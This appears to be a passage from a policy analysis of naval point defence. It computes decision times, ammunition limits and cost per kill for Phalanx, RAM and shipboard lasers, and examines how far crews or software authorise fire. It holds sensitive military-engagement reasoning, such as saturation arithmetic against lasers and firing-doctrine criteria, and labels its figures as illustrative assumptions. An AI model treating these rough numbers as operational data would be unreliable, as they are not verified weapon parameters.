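Decision time is the interval between a usable track and the last useful moment to fire. For a single target, simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of it.

### How far away a ship can see a low missile

The curve of the earth sets the limit. For a radar and a target at known heights in meters,

radar horizon in kilometers ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height).

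The factor 4.12 comes from the earth's radius, with an allowance for the way air normally bends radar beams slightly downward. A radar 20 meters above the water can detect a missile flying at five meters from 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24) = 27.6 kilometers away. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, a typical subsonic speed, covers that distance in 92 seconds. One flying at 850 meters per second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, covers it in 32 seconds.

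Because of the square roots, a taller mast helps only a little. Raising the radar from 20 to 30 meters adds about four kilometers, or 14 seconds against the slower missile and five against the faster one. An attacker that drops from five meters to two cancels most of that gain. Detection at the horizon is also close to the best case, since the radar may not immediately pick out the faint echo of a small missile just above the waves.

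### The last moment to fire

Decision time follows from the detection range:

decision time = (detection range − range at which firing must begin) / target speed − time to form a track.

Firing must begin early enough for the weapon to finish its work before the target gets too close:

range at which firing must begin = nearest acceptable hit + target speed × time the weapon needs.

Navies don't publish most of these values, so the ones used here are round, illustrative assumptions.

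- **Tracking** takes four seconds, enough for three detections by a radar that turns every two seconds.
- **The gun** must stop the target at least one kilometer from the ship. Its shells average 1,000 meters per second, so they take one second to get there, and the burst lasts two. The gun needs three seconds in all.
- **The missile** averages 600 meters per second and needs room to steer, so its nearest acceptable hit is at two kilometers. It needs three seconds to launch and 3.3 to fly, or 6.3 in all.
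- **The laser** must also finish by one kilometer. It takes three seconds to turn and settle on the target and has a dwell time of five, or eight seconds in all. It can damage a missile only within four kilometers.

A few of these assumptions have some support. Carl Schuster, a retired Navy captain, told Lendon that USS Gravely's Phalanx probably fired for two to three seconds in 2024. Walter writes that RAM's infrared detector finishes cooling "within seconds" of the first launch command. The assumed reach of the laser is generous, since today's shipboard lasers have a range of about a mile.

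Take the gun against the slower missile. In the three seconds the gun needs, the missile flies 900 meters, so firing must begin at 1.9 kilometers. The missile takes 86 seconds to get there from the horizon. Subtracting four seconds for tracking leaves 82 seconds for a decision. The same calculation for the other cases, including a drone that the ship first sees five kilometers away, gives these results:

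| Weapon | Missile at 300 m/s, seen at 27.6 km | Missile at 850 m/s, seen at 27.6 km | Drone at 50 m/s, seen at 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 82 s (fire by 1.9 km) | 24 s (fire by 3.6 km) | 73 s (fire by 1.2 km) |
| Missile | 75 s (fire by 3.9 km) | 20 s (fire by 7.4 km) | 50 s (fire by 2.3 km) |
| Laser | 77 s (start by 3.4 km) | No workable window | 68 s (start by 1.4 km) |

Against the slower missile, the time left for a decision differs by only seven seconds among the three weapons, because the missile spends most of its flight beyond the range of all of them. The gun is the oldest of the three and leaves the most time, because it works quickly and has the shortest range. But a crew that used all 82 seconds would be relying on a single burst to save the ship, with the missile about six seconds away.

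Ships' computers have long made a similar calculation. The software in the 1991 program that Roe describes ranked threats by the time left to engage each one. It calculated that time from the threat's range, speed and heading, allowing for the threat's ability to turn.

### Why a laser isn't instantaneous

Laser light crosses four kilometers in about 13 millionths of a second, so there is virtually no flight time and no need to predict where the target will be when the shot arrives. At these ranges, that saves only one second compared with the gun and about three compared with the missile. The laser must then heat the target for five seconds, so under these assumptions it needs more time than either the gun or the missile.

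The crew can recover three seconds of this time by turning the laser toward the target while they are still deciding, which also gives them a magnified view of it. They can't issue RAM's launch commands before deciding, because those commands are irreversible.

The fast missile poses a harder problem. For a laser to have any chance,

dwell time ≤ (laser's reach − nearest acceptable hit) / target speed.

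The beam reaches four kilometers and must hit the missile at least one kilometer from the ship, so it can engage the missile over three kilometers of its approach. The slower missile crosses that distance in ten seconds and the faster one in 3.5 seconds. A five-second dwell is possible against the slower missile but not the faster one, however early the crew decides to fire.

The time left for a decision therefore depends heavily on the laser's dwell time. If the dwell time fell from five seconds to three, a laser that had no chance against the fast missile would leave the crew about 21 seconds to decide. If haze raised it to ten seconds, the laser would need the entire approach even against the slower missile, and the beam would have to hit its mark at maximum range and stay on it. The Congressional Research Service lists "fast engagement times" among the advantages of lasers. That is fair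 when the dwell time is short, but a laser solves the problem of fast missiles only if it is powerful enough.

### What a longer reach buys

A missile can hit the attacker much farther out than a gun can, which lets the crew shoot earlier but doesn't give them more time to decide. Suppose the defending missile can reach nine kilometers and the attacker flies at 300 meters per second. Launch and flight take 18 seconds, so to hit the attacker at nine kilometers, the crew must give the order when it is still 14.4 kilometers away. That leaves them 40 seconds to decide.

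If this shot misses and the ship takes three seconds to notice, a second order goes out with the attacker at 8.1 kilometers, for a hit at 4.8. If that one also misses, there is just time for a third order at 3.9 kilometers, which is the last that can succeed. The price of thinking longer is fewer chances:

| Time taken before the first order | Chances to hit, checking the result after each |
|---|---|
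| Up to 40 s | Three |
| Up to 61 s | Two |
| Up to 75 s | One |

So the missile's longer range gives the crew more time to decide only if they give up the extra shots, which are the main reason to buy a longer-range weapon. A gun crew loses little by waiting, because if shells are effective out to two kilometers, the earliest useful moment to open fire is only two or three seconds before the last.

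Against the missile flying at 850 meters per second, the ship wouldn't have time for a second attempt, even if it fired the first shot without delay. To hit the missile at nine kilometers, the ship would have to start launching almost as soon as it had a track. If that shot missed, the attacker would be about 6.5 kilometers away by the time the ship detected the miss, too close for a new launch order to work. The crew could fire two missiles together, but it couldn't wait to see whether the first one hit before ordering the second.

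A captain could also take the first table as a reason to mix weapons. The crew could fire the missile early and keep the gun in reserve for the last moment. Navies already layer their defenses roughly this way, so the most important decision is often the first one, when the crew knows least about the target.

### A slow drone seen late

The drone in the table flies at a sixth of the slower missile's speed, yet it leaves the crew slightly less time to decide because the ship sees it at 5 kilometers instead of 27.6. This is so although the drone takes 100 seconds to arrive and the missile takes 92.

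Five kilometers is a pessimistic figure for many drones. A drone flying 100 meters above the sea clears the horizon about 60 kilometers from the ship, and at 50 meters per second it takes about 20 minutes to arrive. Whether the radar detects it at that distance depends on the drone's size and material, and on how well the radar separates slow objects from birds and waves. Decision time for a drone can therefore range from almost nothing to several minutes.

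Hesitation does matter more against a faster target. If the crew needs ten more seconds, the drone comes 500 meters closer, the slower missile three kilometers and the faster one 8.5. The drone also takes a minute to cross the laser's three-kilometer effective range, which is long enough to fire, check the result and fire again. Because a small drone leaves less debris than a missile, a crew might even let it come within one kilometer, gaining two seconds for every 100 meters.

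### How quickly people decide

The quickest published response times come from simple tasks. In *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks* (Fox, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023), 29 people watched a display loosely modeled on the Aegis display. In one task, they pressed a button when a hostile track entered or left a quarter of the screen. In another, they pressed a foot pedal when a hostile track vanished or came back, as it might under radar jamming. Average response times ranged from about 0.7 to 1.1 seconds. Hundreds of friendly tracks on the screen slowed responses in both tasks and cut accuracy in the second from 96% to 80%.

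These times are minimums because the hostile tracks were already shown as red circles, so nobody had to identify them or decide whether to shoot.

*Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) came closer to the real job by putting 51 students in charge of air defense on a simulated frigate, with up to ten aircraft on the screen. The students rated each aircraft's threat from five cues, such as its altitude and its reply to an electronic challenge, and launched missiles at the hostile ones. Sometimes a harmless or uncertain aircraft turned hostile. The researchers counted the change as missed if the student did not respond within 15 seconds.

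Students missed about 13% of these changes, including some on aircraft they had looked at directly. A second group, which had a table that logged every change, missed 15%. The difference was not significant, but the second group found the work more mentally demanding and let more attackers hit the ship. Trained sailors would presumably do better than students who had only a short tutorial. Still, 15 seconds is most of the time the fast missile allows, and the result suggests that another display may not help an operator who is already busy.

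The longest times come from a 1975 US Army experiment with a new command post for anti-aircraft missiles, reported in *Analysis of Manual Threat Evaluation and Weapons Assignment (TEWA)* (Jorgensen and Strub, 1979). The Army wanted to know when crews became so overloaded that they should switch to automatic mode. Three officers and six enlisted soldiers faced simulated air raids, and the computer recorded when they pressed each switch. On average, they took 208 seconds to identify a hostile aircraft and assign a weapon to it, and 57 seconds to identify a friendly one. These times exclude about the first 24 seconds after the radar made contact.

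At that pace, a subsonic missile could cover the distance from the horizon to the ship twice before the crew had assigned a weapon. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the soldiers used early consoles and each aircraft in a raid had to wait its turn. But in the researchers' fitted formula, identification takes 60 seconds plus about two seconds for each aircraft in the wave, so waiting explains only part of the delay.

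This step took 92 seconds when the officer sat at the console and entered the weapon assignments personally, and 131 seconds when the officer stood behind the operators and directed them. That difference of about 40 seconds is far larger than the difference in decision time between gun, missile and laser against the subsonic missile. How a crew organizes itself may therefore affect its chances of deciding in time more than which of these weapons it has.

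Officers with combat experience give figures between these extremes. In February 2024 Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, told the television program *60 Minutes* that his ship could see a Houthi ballistic missile one to two minutes before it arrived. That left him 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper gave the same range. These figures are recollections, not measurements, and a ballistic missile falls from high above instead of skimming the sea. But they fit the arithmetic well, since tracking and the interceptor's flight can take up most of a minute or two and leave the captain little time to decide.

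Official estimates of how well ships defend themselves may leave out the crew. *Establishing Human Performance (Decision Making) and Natural Environment Consistency* (Blake and Hummel, 2004) describes the simulations the Navy used to estimate the chance that a ship defeats a whole raid. Most of the systems could run with operators or fully automatically, and the simulations ran them automatically. None yet included a model of the crew, though the designers planned to model one crew member, the electronic-warfare operator, whose equipment had no fully automatic mode. If later simulations work the same way, their results describe a ship in automatic mode, and a crew that insists on approving each shot might do worse.

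### When speed forces automatic fire

People often defend automatic fire on the grounds that missiles are too fast for humans. This is largely right for the missile at 850 meters per second. Even if the radar detects it at the horizon, the crew has only 20 to 24 seconds. A practiced crew that expects an attack might manage with the 9 to 15 seconds that Smith describes, but a crew that is surprised or has other tracks to watch probably would not.

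If the ship doesn't detect the fast missile until it is 9.1 kilometers away, the range at which early Phalanx guns picked up their targets, the gun leaves 2.5 seconds for a decision. That is enough time for a person to notice a new symbol but not much else. A defending missile would be about two seconds too late even if the computer fired it as soon as it had a track. Against the slower missile, the gun leaves 20 seconds and a defending missile leaves 13, so late detection can justify automatic fire even for a subsonic attacker.

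Supervising an automatic weapon takes time too. The computer fires before the last possible moment, so the operator has less time to stop a shot than to order one. Between 9.1 kilometers and the 3.6 kilometers at which early Phalanx guns opened fire, an operator has 18 seconds to object if the target flies at 300 meters per second and 6.5 seconds if it flies at 850. ARI's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* puts the time supervisors have to step in on fast American systems in the "low single-digit seconds." This figure is an assertion in a policy argument, but if it is roughly right, only an operator who is already watching the right track and already has doubts could use that time.

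The claim is much weaker for a subsonic missile detected at the horizon. The crew then has more than 70 seconds, which is enough for a person to give an order if machines do the tracking and the crew has prepared. Roe's typical sequence from detection to engagement takes 20 to 70 seconds, so it would fit. If the crew deliberated, it would lose its second and third shots, which is a good reason to act quickly, but it would still have some choice.

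When a ship sees a lone slow drone several kilometers away, the need for speed is a weak argument for automatic fire. The crew has about a minute to decide, and a mistake in timing does little harm. The argument is somewhat stronger if the drone appears much closer. At 1.5 kilometers, the crew has only three seconds to decide whether to fire the gun and can no longer use the defending missile. A rule based on the time remaining, like the calculation in Roe's program, would therefore be better than one based on the target's speed alone, because it would treat the late drone and the fast missile alike.

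A more serious objection is that the arithmetic assumes the crew knows what it is looking at. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea and hit one. After hours of real drone and missile attacks, its crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The data link that shares tracks between ships and aircraft had been working only intermittently, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, and the ship also had trouble with its friend-or-foe equipment and radar picture.

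When the Navy shot down its own jet, a person made the decision to fire, and investigators found that decision "neither reasonable nor prudent," Task & Purpose reports. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but almost five minutes passed after the first warning without an order to stop firing, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025).

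A computer working from the same faulty tracks and missing replies might well have fired too, and sooner, so the crew's bad judgment is weak evidence that a machine would have done better. The case also shows that a crew that believes a missile is seconds away is under the same pressure whether or not the belief is true. Extra time helps only if the crew can use it to learn something, for instance by challenging the aircraft again, calling it on the radio, or looking at it through a telescope like the one on a laser mount.

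## How many targets each weapon can engage before it is exhausted

When many targets arrive, a weapon may run out of shells, missiles or cooling, or the targets may come faster than it can engage them. Guns and missile launchers carry a fixed number of shots. A laser doesn't, and Admiral Caudle has said it has "an infinite magazine," according to TWZ. But a laser engages one target at a time, so an attacker can overwhelm it without exhausting it.

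### Phalanx

Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft and 3,000 a minute at "asymmetric threats" such as small boats, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). Its 1,550 rounds therefore last 21 seconds at the higher rate and 31 seconds at the lower one.

Schuster estimated that USS Gravely's gun fired for two to three seconds. Bursts of that length would give Phalanx 6 to 10 engagements at the higher rate of fire and 10 to 15 at the lower. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes 21 seconds of fire as "enough for several engagement sequences," which is consistent with these figures. Phalanx could engage fewer targets if some needed a second burst.

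The gun's first production version carried 989 rounds and fired 3,000 a minute, so it could shoot for about 20 seconds. The magazine has since grown by more than half, but the top rate of fire has also grown by half, so the extra shells make each burst denser and the gun can fire for only about as long as before. According to NavWeaps, from 1988 the gun's software saved ammunition by matching the length of each burst to the type of target, which let the gun engage more targets.

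Reloading the first version took two people 10 to 30 minutes. Later versions use a preloaded cassette, which cuts the time to less than five minutes. A subsonic missile takes about a minute and a half to fly in from the horizon, so a crew can reload only between attacks.

### The Rolling Airframe Missile

SeaRAM holds 11 missiles and the larger RAM launcher holds 21. The number of targets each can engage depends on how many missiles the ship fires at each target. The Congressional Research Service notes that ships might sometimes need two of their longer-range missiles for each attacker, and the same could apply to RAM.

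Suppose each missile has an 80% chance of hitting. This illustrative figure is lower than the test results because combat is likely to be harder.

- **One missile per target:** SeaRAM can engage 11 attackers and stops about nine of them on average.
- **Two at once:** the chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, but SeaRAM can engage only five attackers, with one missile left over.
- **One, then a second only if the first misses:** the chance of failure is again 4%, but each attacker uses up only 1.2 missiles on average, so 11 missiles cover about nine attackers.

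A launcher can engage nearly twice as many targets if the ship checks the result of the first shot before firing a second. But a ship has no time to check when the attacker flies at 850 meters per second, so the same launcher can engage only about half as many fast missiles as slow ones. RAM's software recovers some of this loss by letting a missile look for another target if an earlier missile has already destroyed the one it was fired at.

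This arithmetic also holds only if one miss doesn't make another more likely. If the ship gives both missiles the same bad data, the second adds little to the chance of a hit. Faults of that general kind caused several of the misses in the 2015 tests.

Sailors reload SeaRAM by hand, which they are unlikely to attempt under attack. The larger missiles in a destroyer's vertical launch cells are even harder to replace, because the ship has to go to a port or a calm anchorage, sometimes hundreds of miles away. The Navy is developing a way to reload these cells at sea but has not yet put it into service, according to Laser Wars' *The Navy's Long Cruise to a Laser Fleet*.

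Most of the evidence that ships run short of missiles concerns these larger ones. A destroyer has 90 or 96 cells. Some hold land-attack or anti-submarine weapons, which leaves a few dozen for air defense. In 15 months of fighting in the Red Sea, American surface ships fired nearly 400 munitions. The published breakdown includes 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 air-defense missiles and 160 shells from 5-inch guns, but no RAM.

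### Electrical power and heat

A laser can keep firing as long as it works, the ship has fuel, and the generators and cooling equipment can keep up. Each shot uses little energy. A 60-kilowatt laser that turns 30% of its electricity into light (a round assumption) draws 200 kilowatts, so a five-second shot uses about 0.28 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric oven uses in seven minutes.

The difficulty is supplying that much power at once and removing the heat. Phalanx draws 70 kilowatts while tracking a target, according to General Dynamics, so the laser needs almost three times as much. The laser produces 140 kilowatts of waste heat while it fires. If the cooling equipment could remove only 50 kilowatts, the laser could fire for an average of 21 seconds in each minute, enough for four five-second shots. It might fire more often at first by letting its coolant warm up, but then it would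 have to pause. Public accounts of HELIOS include no figure for how long it can fire before pausing.

Under the same assumptions, a 600-kilowatt laser would draw two megawatts and give off 1.4 megawatts of heat. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Navy, in guidance Caudle issued in February 2026, called for investment in the "power, thermal, and integration upgrades" that lasers need to move beyond experiments.

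Using ships with more electricity can avoid the limits of existing destroyers. In October 2025 the Navy fired a 30-kilowatt laser on a pallet from the flight deck of the aircraft carrier USS George H.W. Bush, using power from the ship's reactors. The Army and Navy are also planning a laser in a container, starting at 150 kilowatts and perhaps growing to 300 or more. A container makes a laser easier to install and move between ships, but the laser still needs a source of electricity and cooling.

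### A saturation attack on a laser

Suppose that a laser needs five seconds to disable a drone and three to turn to the next. That is eight seconds per target:

targets engaged ≈ duration of the attack / (dwell time + turning time)

The laser can stop seven drones in a minute. In a 30-second attack, it can stop three, or four if it is already pointing at the first. Thirty seconds is realistic because today's lasers reach about a mile, which a drone flying at 50 meters per second covers in 32 seconds. If ten such drones arrive together, six or seven get past the laser even though it still has power to fire.

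Changing the laser changes the result as follows:

| Laser | Time per target | Drones stopped in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 s | 3 or 4 |
| One-third of the power | 18 s | 1 |
| Twice the power | 5.5 s | 5 or 6 |
| Two lasers | 8 s each | 6 to 8 |

These figures assume that dwell time is inversely proportional to power, which somewhat overstates the weak laser's performance because it ignores heat loss. HELIOS is a real example of a laser that was weaker than planned. In May 2025 Admiral Kilby told Congress that it had reached only a third of its intended power in testing, according to Laser Wars' *Last Ride of the HELIOS*. It reached full power later that year, before shooting down four drones, according to Defense Daily's *HELIOS Shipboard Laser System Successfully Tested In Counter-UAS Uses*.

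More power has a limited effect because it doesn't make the turret turn faster. Even a laser that disabled drones instantly could deal with only ten or eleven in 30 seconds. A second laser helps more. The Congressional Research Service suggests adding one, comparing this to the several Phalanx mounts on some ships. But if all the drones come from one side, the ship's superstructure may block one laser's view. The ship must also avoid aiming both lasers at the same drone.

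Missiles are much harder for a laser to handle than drones. Under the assumptions used for decision time, the beam reaches four kilometers and must defeat the missile before it comes within one kilometer. A missile flying at 300 meters per second crosses those three kilometers in ten seconds. If several arrive together, each laser has time to engage only one.

### Mixing the weapons

The same 30-second drone attack can be used to compare the other weapons. NavWeaps gives the gun's maximum effective range as about 1,500 meters, so the gun also has roughly 30 seconds to engage the drones. This comparison assumes that the gun spends five seconds on each drone, including a two-second burst, the flight of the shells, and the time to turn and check. It also assumes that a RAM launcher fires every three seconds and that every engagement succeeds.

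| Weapon | Engagements before reloading | Drones stopped in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, lower rate | 15 | 6 |
| SeaRAM | 11 single shots or 5 pairs | 10, or 5 with pairs |
| 21-round RAM launcher | 21 single shots or 10 pairs | 10, or 5 with pairs |
| One laser | No fixed number | 3 or 4 |

The laser can fire the most shots before it is exhausted, but it stops the fewest drones. SeaRAM stops the most but has almost no missiles left afterwards. A gun and a laser together could stop nine or ten drones without using a missile, provided that they engage different targets.

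The laser's advantage grows if the attacks continue. The gun would fire six bursts at each of the first two waves, leaving only three for the third unless the crew had five minutes to reload. The laser could stop three or four drones in every wave, as long as its cooling kept up.

A laser is more useful against a long series of small attacks than against a single large one. The early Red Sea fighting may have been closer to a series of small attacks. By mid-February 2024, after about four months, five destroyers had shot down more than 91 missiles and drones, an average of about 18 per ship. But the average doesn't show whether some raids were large. Many of the attacks were also aimed at merchant ships, which a laser with a range of a mile could protect only if the destroyer stayed very close.

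### Cost per shot and cost per kill

The most detailed American cost figures come from an October 2021 Navy paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The British government gives the cost of a DragonFire shot in *Boost for armed forces as new laser weapon takes down high-speed drones*. TWZ gives the price of recent versions of RAM.

| Item | Cost | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| One RAM missile | About $1 million | Early 2026 |
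| One DragonFire shot | £10 | November 2025 |
| One shot, 60-kilowatt US laser | $1.15 | October 2021 |
| One shot, 480-kilowatt US laser | $9.20 | October 2021 |
| A 60-kilowatt laser, integrated with the ship | About $100 million | October 2021 |
| A 250-kilowatt laser | Up to $200 million | October 2021 |
| Other comparable shipboard weapon systems | $70 million to $150 million, plus installation | October 2021 |

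The 480-kilowatt shot has eight times the power of the 60-kilowatt shot and costs exactly eight times as much. The Navy therefore seems to have assumed the same firing time for both and counted mainly the fuel cost, which doesn't depend on whether the shot works.

The cost of a kill includes the failures and a share of the purchase price:

cost per kill = purchase price / lifetime kills + cost per shot / chance of success

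If a $100 million laser shoots down 100 drones over its lifetime, each kill costs about $1 million, roughly the price of a RAM, but at 1,000 drones the cost falls to about $100,000 each. Electricity adds little to either figure. Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, said in 2024 that more than $100,000 a shot was "getting too expensive" against drones.

Whether this comparison is fair depends on what the laser replaces. The Navy estimates that a missile launcher and its equipment cost about as much as a laser. If a new ship gets one or the other, the purchase prices nearly cancel, and the laser's lower cost per shot becomes the main difference. If the Navy adds a laser to a ship that already has a launcher, the whole $100 million is an added cost. The second case is closer to current policy, since Caudle wrote in the U.S. Navy's *C-NOte #10* (2026) that directed energy "is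 not a replacement for missiles, guns" or other weapons.

Early lasers would also be expensive to develop. In 2023 David Kiel, an official at the Office of Naval Research, estimated that fielding the first laser with a formal program would cost about $1 billion. In its 2021 paper, the Navy said it was too early to assign lasers a meaningful value for their contribution to a ship's defense.

Comparing a missile's price with that of the drone it destroys can also mislead, because it leaves out the value of the ship being defended. General Erik Kurilla, who then led American forces in the Middle East, told lawmakers in 2024 that he wanted lasers to save expensive missiles, but that it would be worse to let a drone hit a "$2 billion ship with 300 sailors on it." Even without counting the sailors' lives, a $1 million missile is worth firing if it lowers the chance of losing the ship by at least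 one in 2,000.

The limited supply of missiles is a better reason. The Pentagon requested $133.5 million for RAM in fiscal year 2027, down from $155.6 million the year before, according to the Department of War. At $1 million each, the request would pay for at most about 130 missiles, enough to fill six of the 21-round launchers. Filling one launcher on each of the 72 destroyers in the Navy's plans would take about 1,500 missiles, or 11 years of purchases at that rate. The real need is smaller, because some ships will get SeaRAM and the Navy already has a stock of missiles. Even so, the Navy couldn't quickly replace the missiles it used in a long war.

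### From magazine depth to firing policy

A commander with few missiles has a reason to ration them, and Caudle, the head of the Navy, expects lasers to make this a regular part of the job. He wrote that commanders "will increasingly determine which threats require kinetic engagement," meaning a shell or missile, and which they can leave to directed energy. This is good evidence of what he wants, but not that crews already work this way. It also doesn't settle whether an officer will choose the weapon for each target or set criteria beforehand. Rationing doesn't require a human at the moment of firing, since Phalanx's software has limited the gun's bursts for decades.

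There is little evidence that scarcity made captains hold fire in the Red Sea. By February 2024 the Navy had fired more than 100 Standard missiles there, costing up to $4 million each. This is understandable, since holding fire would have put the ship at risk.

Defensive missiles compete with strike missiles for space in a ship's vertical launch cells, which is Caudle's main argument for saving defensive missiles. He told Congress in May 2026 that every cell holding one is a lost opportunity for a long-range strike. To illustrate this, Laser Wars counts 207 Tomahawk strike missiles fired at Iran by nine ships with up to 864 cells, and suggests that about three-quarters of the cells were committed to self-defense. The count doesn't establish that share, because the ships may also have carried Tomahawks that they didn't fire, and some cells may have held anti-submarine rockets.

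RAM has its own launcher, so a laser that only replaces RAM frees no cells. To free them, the laser must take over targets that the crew would otherwise shoot down farther out, and the crew must let those targets come within about a mile. Under the assumptions used for decision time, the crew must launch a RAM before a slow drone is 2.3 kilometers from the ship. It is too late to launch one once the drone is within the laser's range, so the crew would have to give up the missile shot before knowing whether the laser would work, with only guns as a backup. This inference rests on approximate ranges, but it suggests that cautious captains will save fewer missiles than Caudle hopes until lasers have a longer range.

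The low cost of a laser shot might also make crews more willing to let a machine fire. If the target is a decoy or a false track, a laser wastes about a dollar of fuel, while a RAM wastes $1 million. A navy could reasonably accept weaker evidence that an object exists before firing the laser automatically, though there is no public evidence that any navy has done so. But the laser loses eight seconds on each decoy, so three or four decoys could occupy it completely in a 30-second attack.

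A cheap shot may justify firing with less proof that a target is real, but not with less proof that it is hostile. When USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet, the price of the missile was a trivial part of the loss, and shooting down the jet for one dollar would have been just as bad.

Large numbers of targets affect the decision more directly, because a person or a machine has to rank them. The evidence is strongest here, since navies built ranking into their software long ago. Early Phalanx guns already ranked their own targets, and Horowitz writes that crews switch to automatic mode because of large numbers of threats.

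A laser adds to this pressure because it engages one target at a time. If an operator took three seconds to choose each new target after the previous one fell, the time per target would rise from 8 seconds to 11, and the laser would stop two or three drones in 30 seconds instead of three or four. But an operator who chose the next target while the beam was still on the current one would lose no time. An attack by many drones is therefore a better reason to let software propose the firing order than to let it fire without permission.

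## What the crew decides and what the software decides

The same software can recommend a shot or fire on its own, depending on how the crew has set it up. Public documents describe this division of work fairly well for guns and missiles but much less fully for lasers, especially whether the crew or the software identifies the target and orders the shot.

### Six weapons, step by step

In the table, D marks an entry that a public source documents, and I marks an inference from how the weapon works or what its makers have said. U means the answer is undisclosed. "Either" means that a person can do the step each time or authorize the machine in advance to do it.

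| Step | Phalanx | RAM fired through the combat system | SeaRAM | ODIN | HELIOS | DragonFire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Machine (D) | Machine (D) | Machine (D) | Human (D) | Machine (D) | Machine, in trials (D) |
| Tracking | Machine (D) | Machine (D) | Machine (D) | Machine (I) | Machine (D) | Machine (D) |
| Identification | Machine (D) | Mostly machine (D) | Machine (D) | Human (I) | U | U |
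| Weapon choice | Only one gun; machine ranks targets (D) | Either (D) | Only one launcher; machine ranks targets (I) | Human (I) | U | U |
| Authorization | Either (D) | Either (D) | Either (I) | Human (I) | Human (I) | Human (I) |
| Firing | Machine aims (D) | Machine aims, missile steers itself (D) | Machine aims, missile steers itself (D) | Machine holds beam (I) | Human picks aimpoint (D), machine holds beam (I) | Machine holds beam (D) |
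| Kill assessment | Machine (D) | Machine (I) | Machine (D) | U | U | U |

The evidence is best for Phalanx. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a Navy training text, describes its two modes and the override that lets an operator break off an engagement. The same text covers the Ship Self-Defense System, which can either recommend firing RAM or fire it.

The U.S. Navy lists no operator modes for SeaRAM, but the mount's threat evaluation comes from Phalanx, so the crew can probably choose between the same two modes.

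The evidence for the ODIN column is weaker because it comes mainly from one press account of a sailor detecting and targeting a drone. For HELIOS, the 2021 land test showed that Aegis can supply the track, but no public source explains who then decides that the track is hostile.

Seven of the 21 entries for the lasers are U, and most of the other entries in the ODIN column are inferred. The gun and the two missile systems have no U entries. These gaps don't show whether lasers are highly automated. Some of the procedures may not have existed when officials described the weapons. In June 2022, with HELIOS already going onto USS Preble, the Navy and Lockheed Martin were still working out how crews should train on it and use it, according to Fabey (2022).

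### Doctrine, approval and veto

A crew can control an automatic weapon by setting rules in advance, by approving each shot, or by stopping a shot the machine has chosen. Most ships can combine these.

Engagement doctrine is the first kind of control. Navies keep their real rules secret, but an invented one might tell the combat system to fire RAM automatically at any track that is

- faster than 200 meters per second,
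- lower than 50 meters,
- within 10 kilometers and heading for the ship,
- silent when challenged, and
- outside the sector where the ship's own helicopter is flying.

People write such a rule hours or days before the attack, when they have time to think, argue and ask for advice. But they can't know what will be in the sky when something meets the criteria.

Drones make the rules harder to write. A drone flying at 50 meters per second would be below the minimum speed in this example. Lowering the minimum to 40 would cover the drone, but also helicopters and light aircraft. The ship would then depend almost entirely on the friend-or-foe challenge and the protected sector to avoid shooting at the wrong thing. A sensible crew might write two rules, with automatic fire for fast tracks and only a recommendation for slow ones, because a slow drone seen several kilometers away leaves about a minute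 for a decision.

A person who approves each shot can judge the particular object, but has seconds instead of hours to do so. The operator can reject an object that the software wrongly flags as a target, but is much less likely to notice a missile that the software fails to flag.

The veto is the most demanding form of control for the operator, who must notice the machine's mistake and act before the shot does damage. The time available depends on the weapon.

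### What an operator can still stop

A Phalanx fires up to 75 rounds a second in bursts of two or three seconds. Even in very simple radar-display experiments, people took about a second to press a button. An operator who reacted that quickly could stop a two-second burst halfway through, but up to 75 shells would already be in the air, and they would reach a target one kilometer away in about another second. Stopping the gun saves ammunition and prevents a second burst, but it does little to protect an aircraft that the gun has already fired at.

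The crew can't call back a RAM after launch, because the missile receives no commands from the ship in flight. The last chance to stop it is during the few seconds of launch preparation. The preparation commands are irreversible, so even if the crew stopped the launch then, the ship would probably lose the use of that missile.

A laser gives the operator much more opportunity to call off an attack after it starts. According to the Royal Navy's *Laser downs drones in successful trial of possible future naval weapon* (2024), DragonFire must typically keep its beam on the same spot for around ten seconds. An operator who realizes after three seconds that the target is friendly may still have time to switch off the laser before the aircraft breaks up. The laser's telescope also keeps a magnified picture of the target on the screen throughout, which can help the operator recognize a mistake.

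The more powerful a laser is, the less time the crew has to interrupt it before it does damage. In the worked example, a 60-kilowatt laser takes 1.8 seconds to melt through a three-millimeter aluminum sheet, ignoring heat loss. A 600-kilowatt laser would take 0.18 seconds under the same conditions, which is less than a person's reaction time. A laser strong enough to stop missiles could therefore be about as hard to interrupt as a gun, at least if it hit something with a thin skin, such as a friendly aircraft.

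Switching off the laser also doesn't undo harm already done. The Congressional Research Service lists permanent eye damage, including blindness, as a risk of shipboard lasers. A pilot looking toward the ship could suffer such damage well before the aircraft's skin began to melt.

A crew can also start with the laser at low power. The laser on USS Ponce offered "escalating options," from dazzling a target to destroying it, according to Marine Link. Dazzling first lets the crew see how the target reacts and correct a mistake before destroying it. This suits a single unidentified drone in peacetime, but it takes too long against a swarm. Five seconds of dazzling before each shot would raise the time per target from 8 seconds to 13, and the laser would stop two drones in half a minute instead of three or four.

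### What the laser operator does

The Ponce laser's controls are the best described. According to gCaptain, an officer at a single console could operate every function and, "if commanded, fire the laser weapon," so the person at the controls did not necessarily authorize the shot. Navy Times (2014) describes a flat screen and a controller like that of a video game. A photograph by Bruns (2017), in *USS Ponce Laser Weapon System*, shows a chief electronics technician tracking a small drone at the console, so senior enlisted sailors ran it as well.

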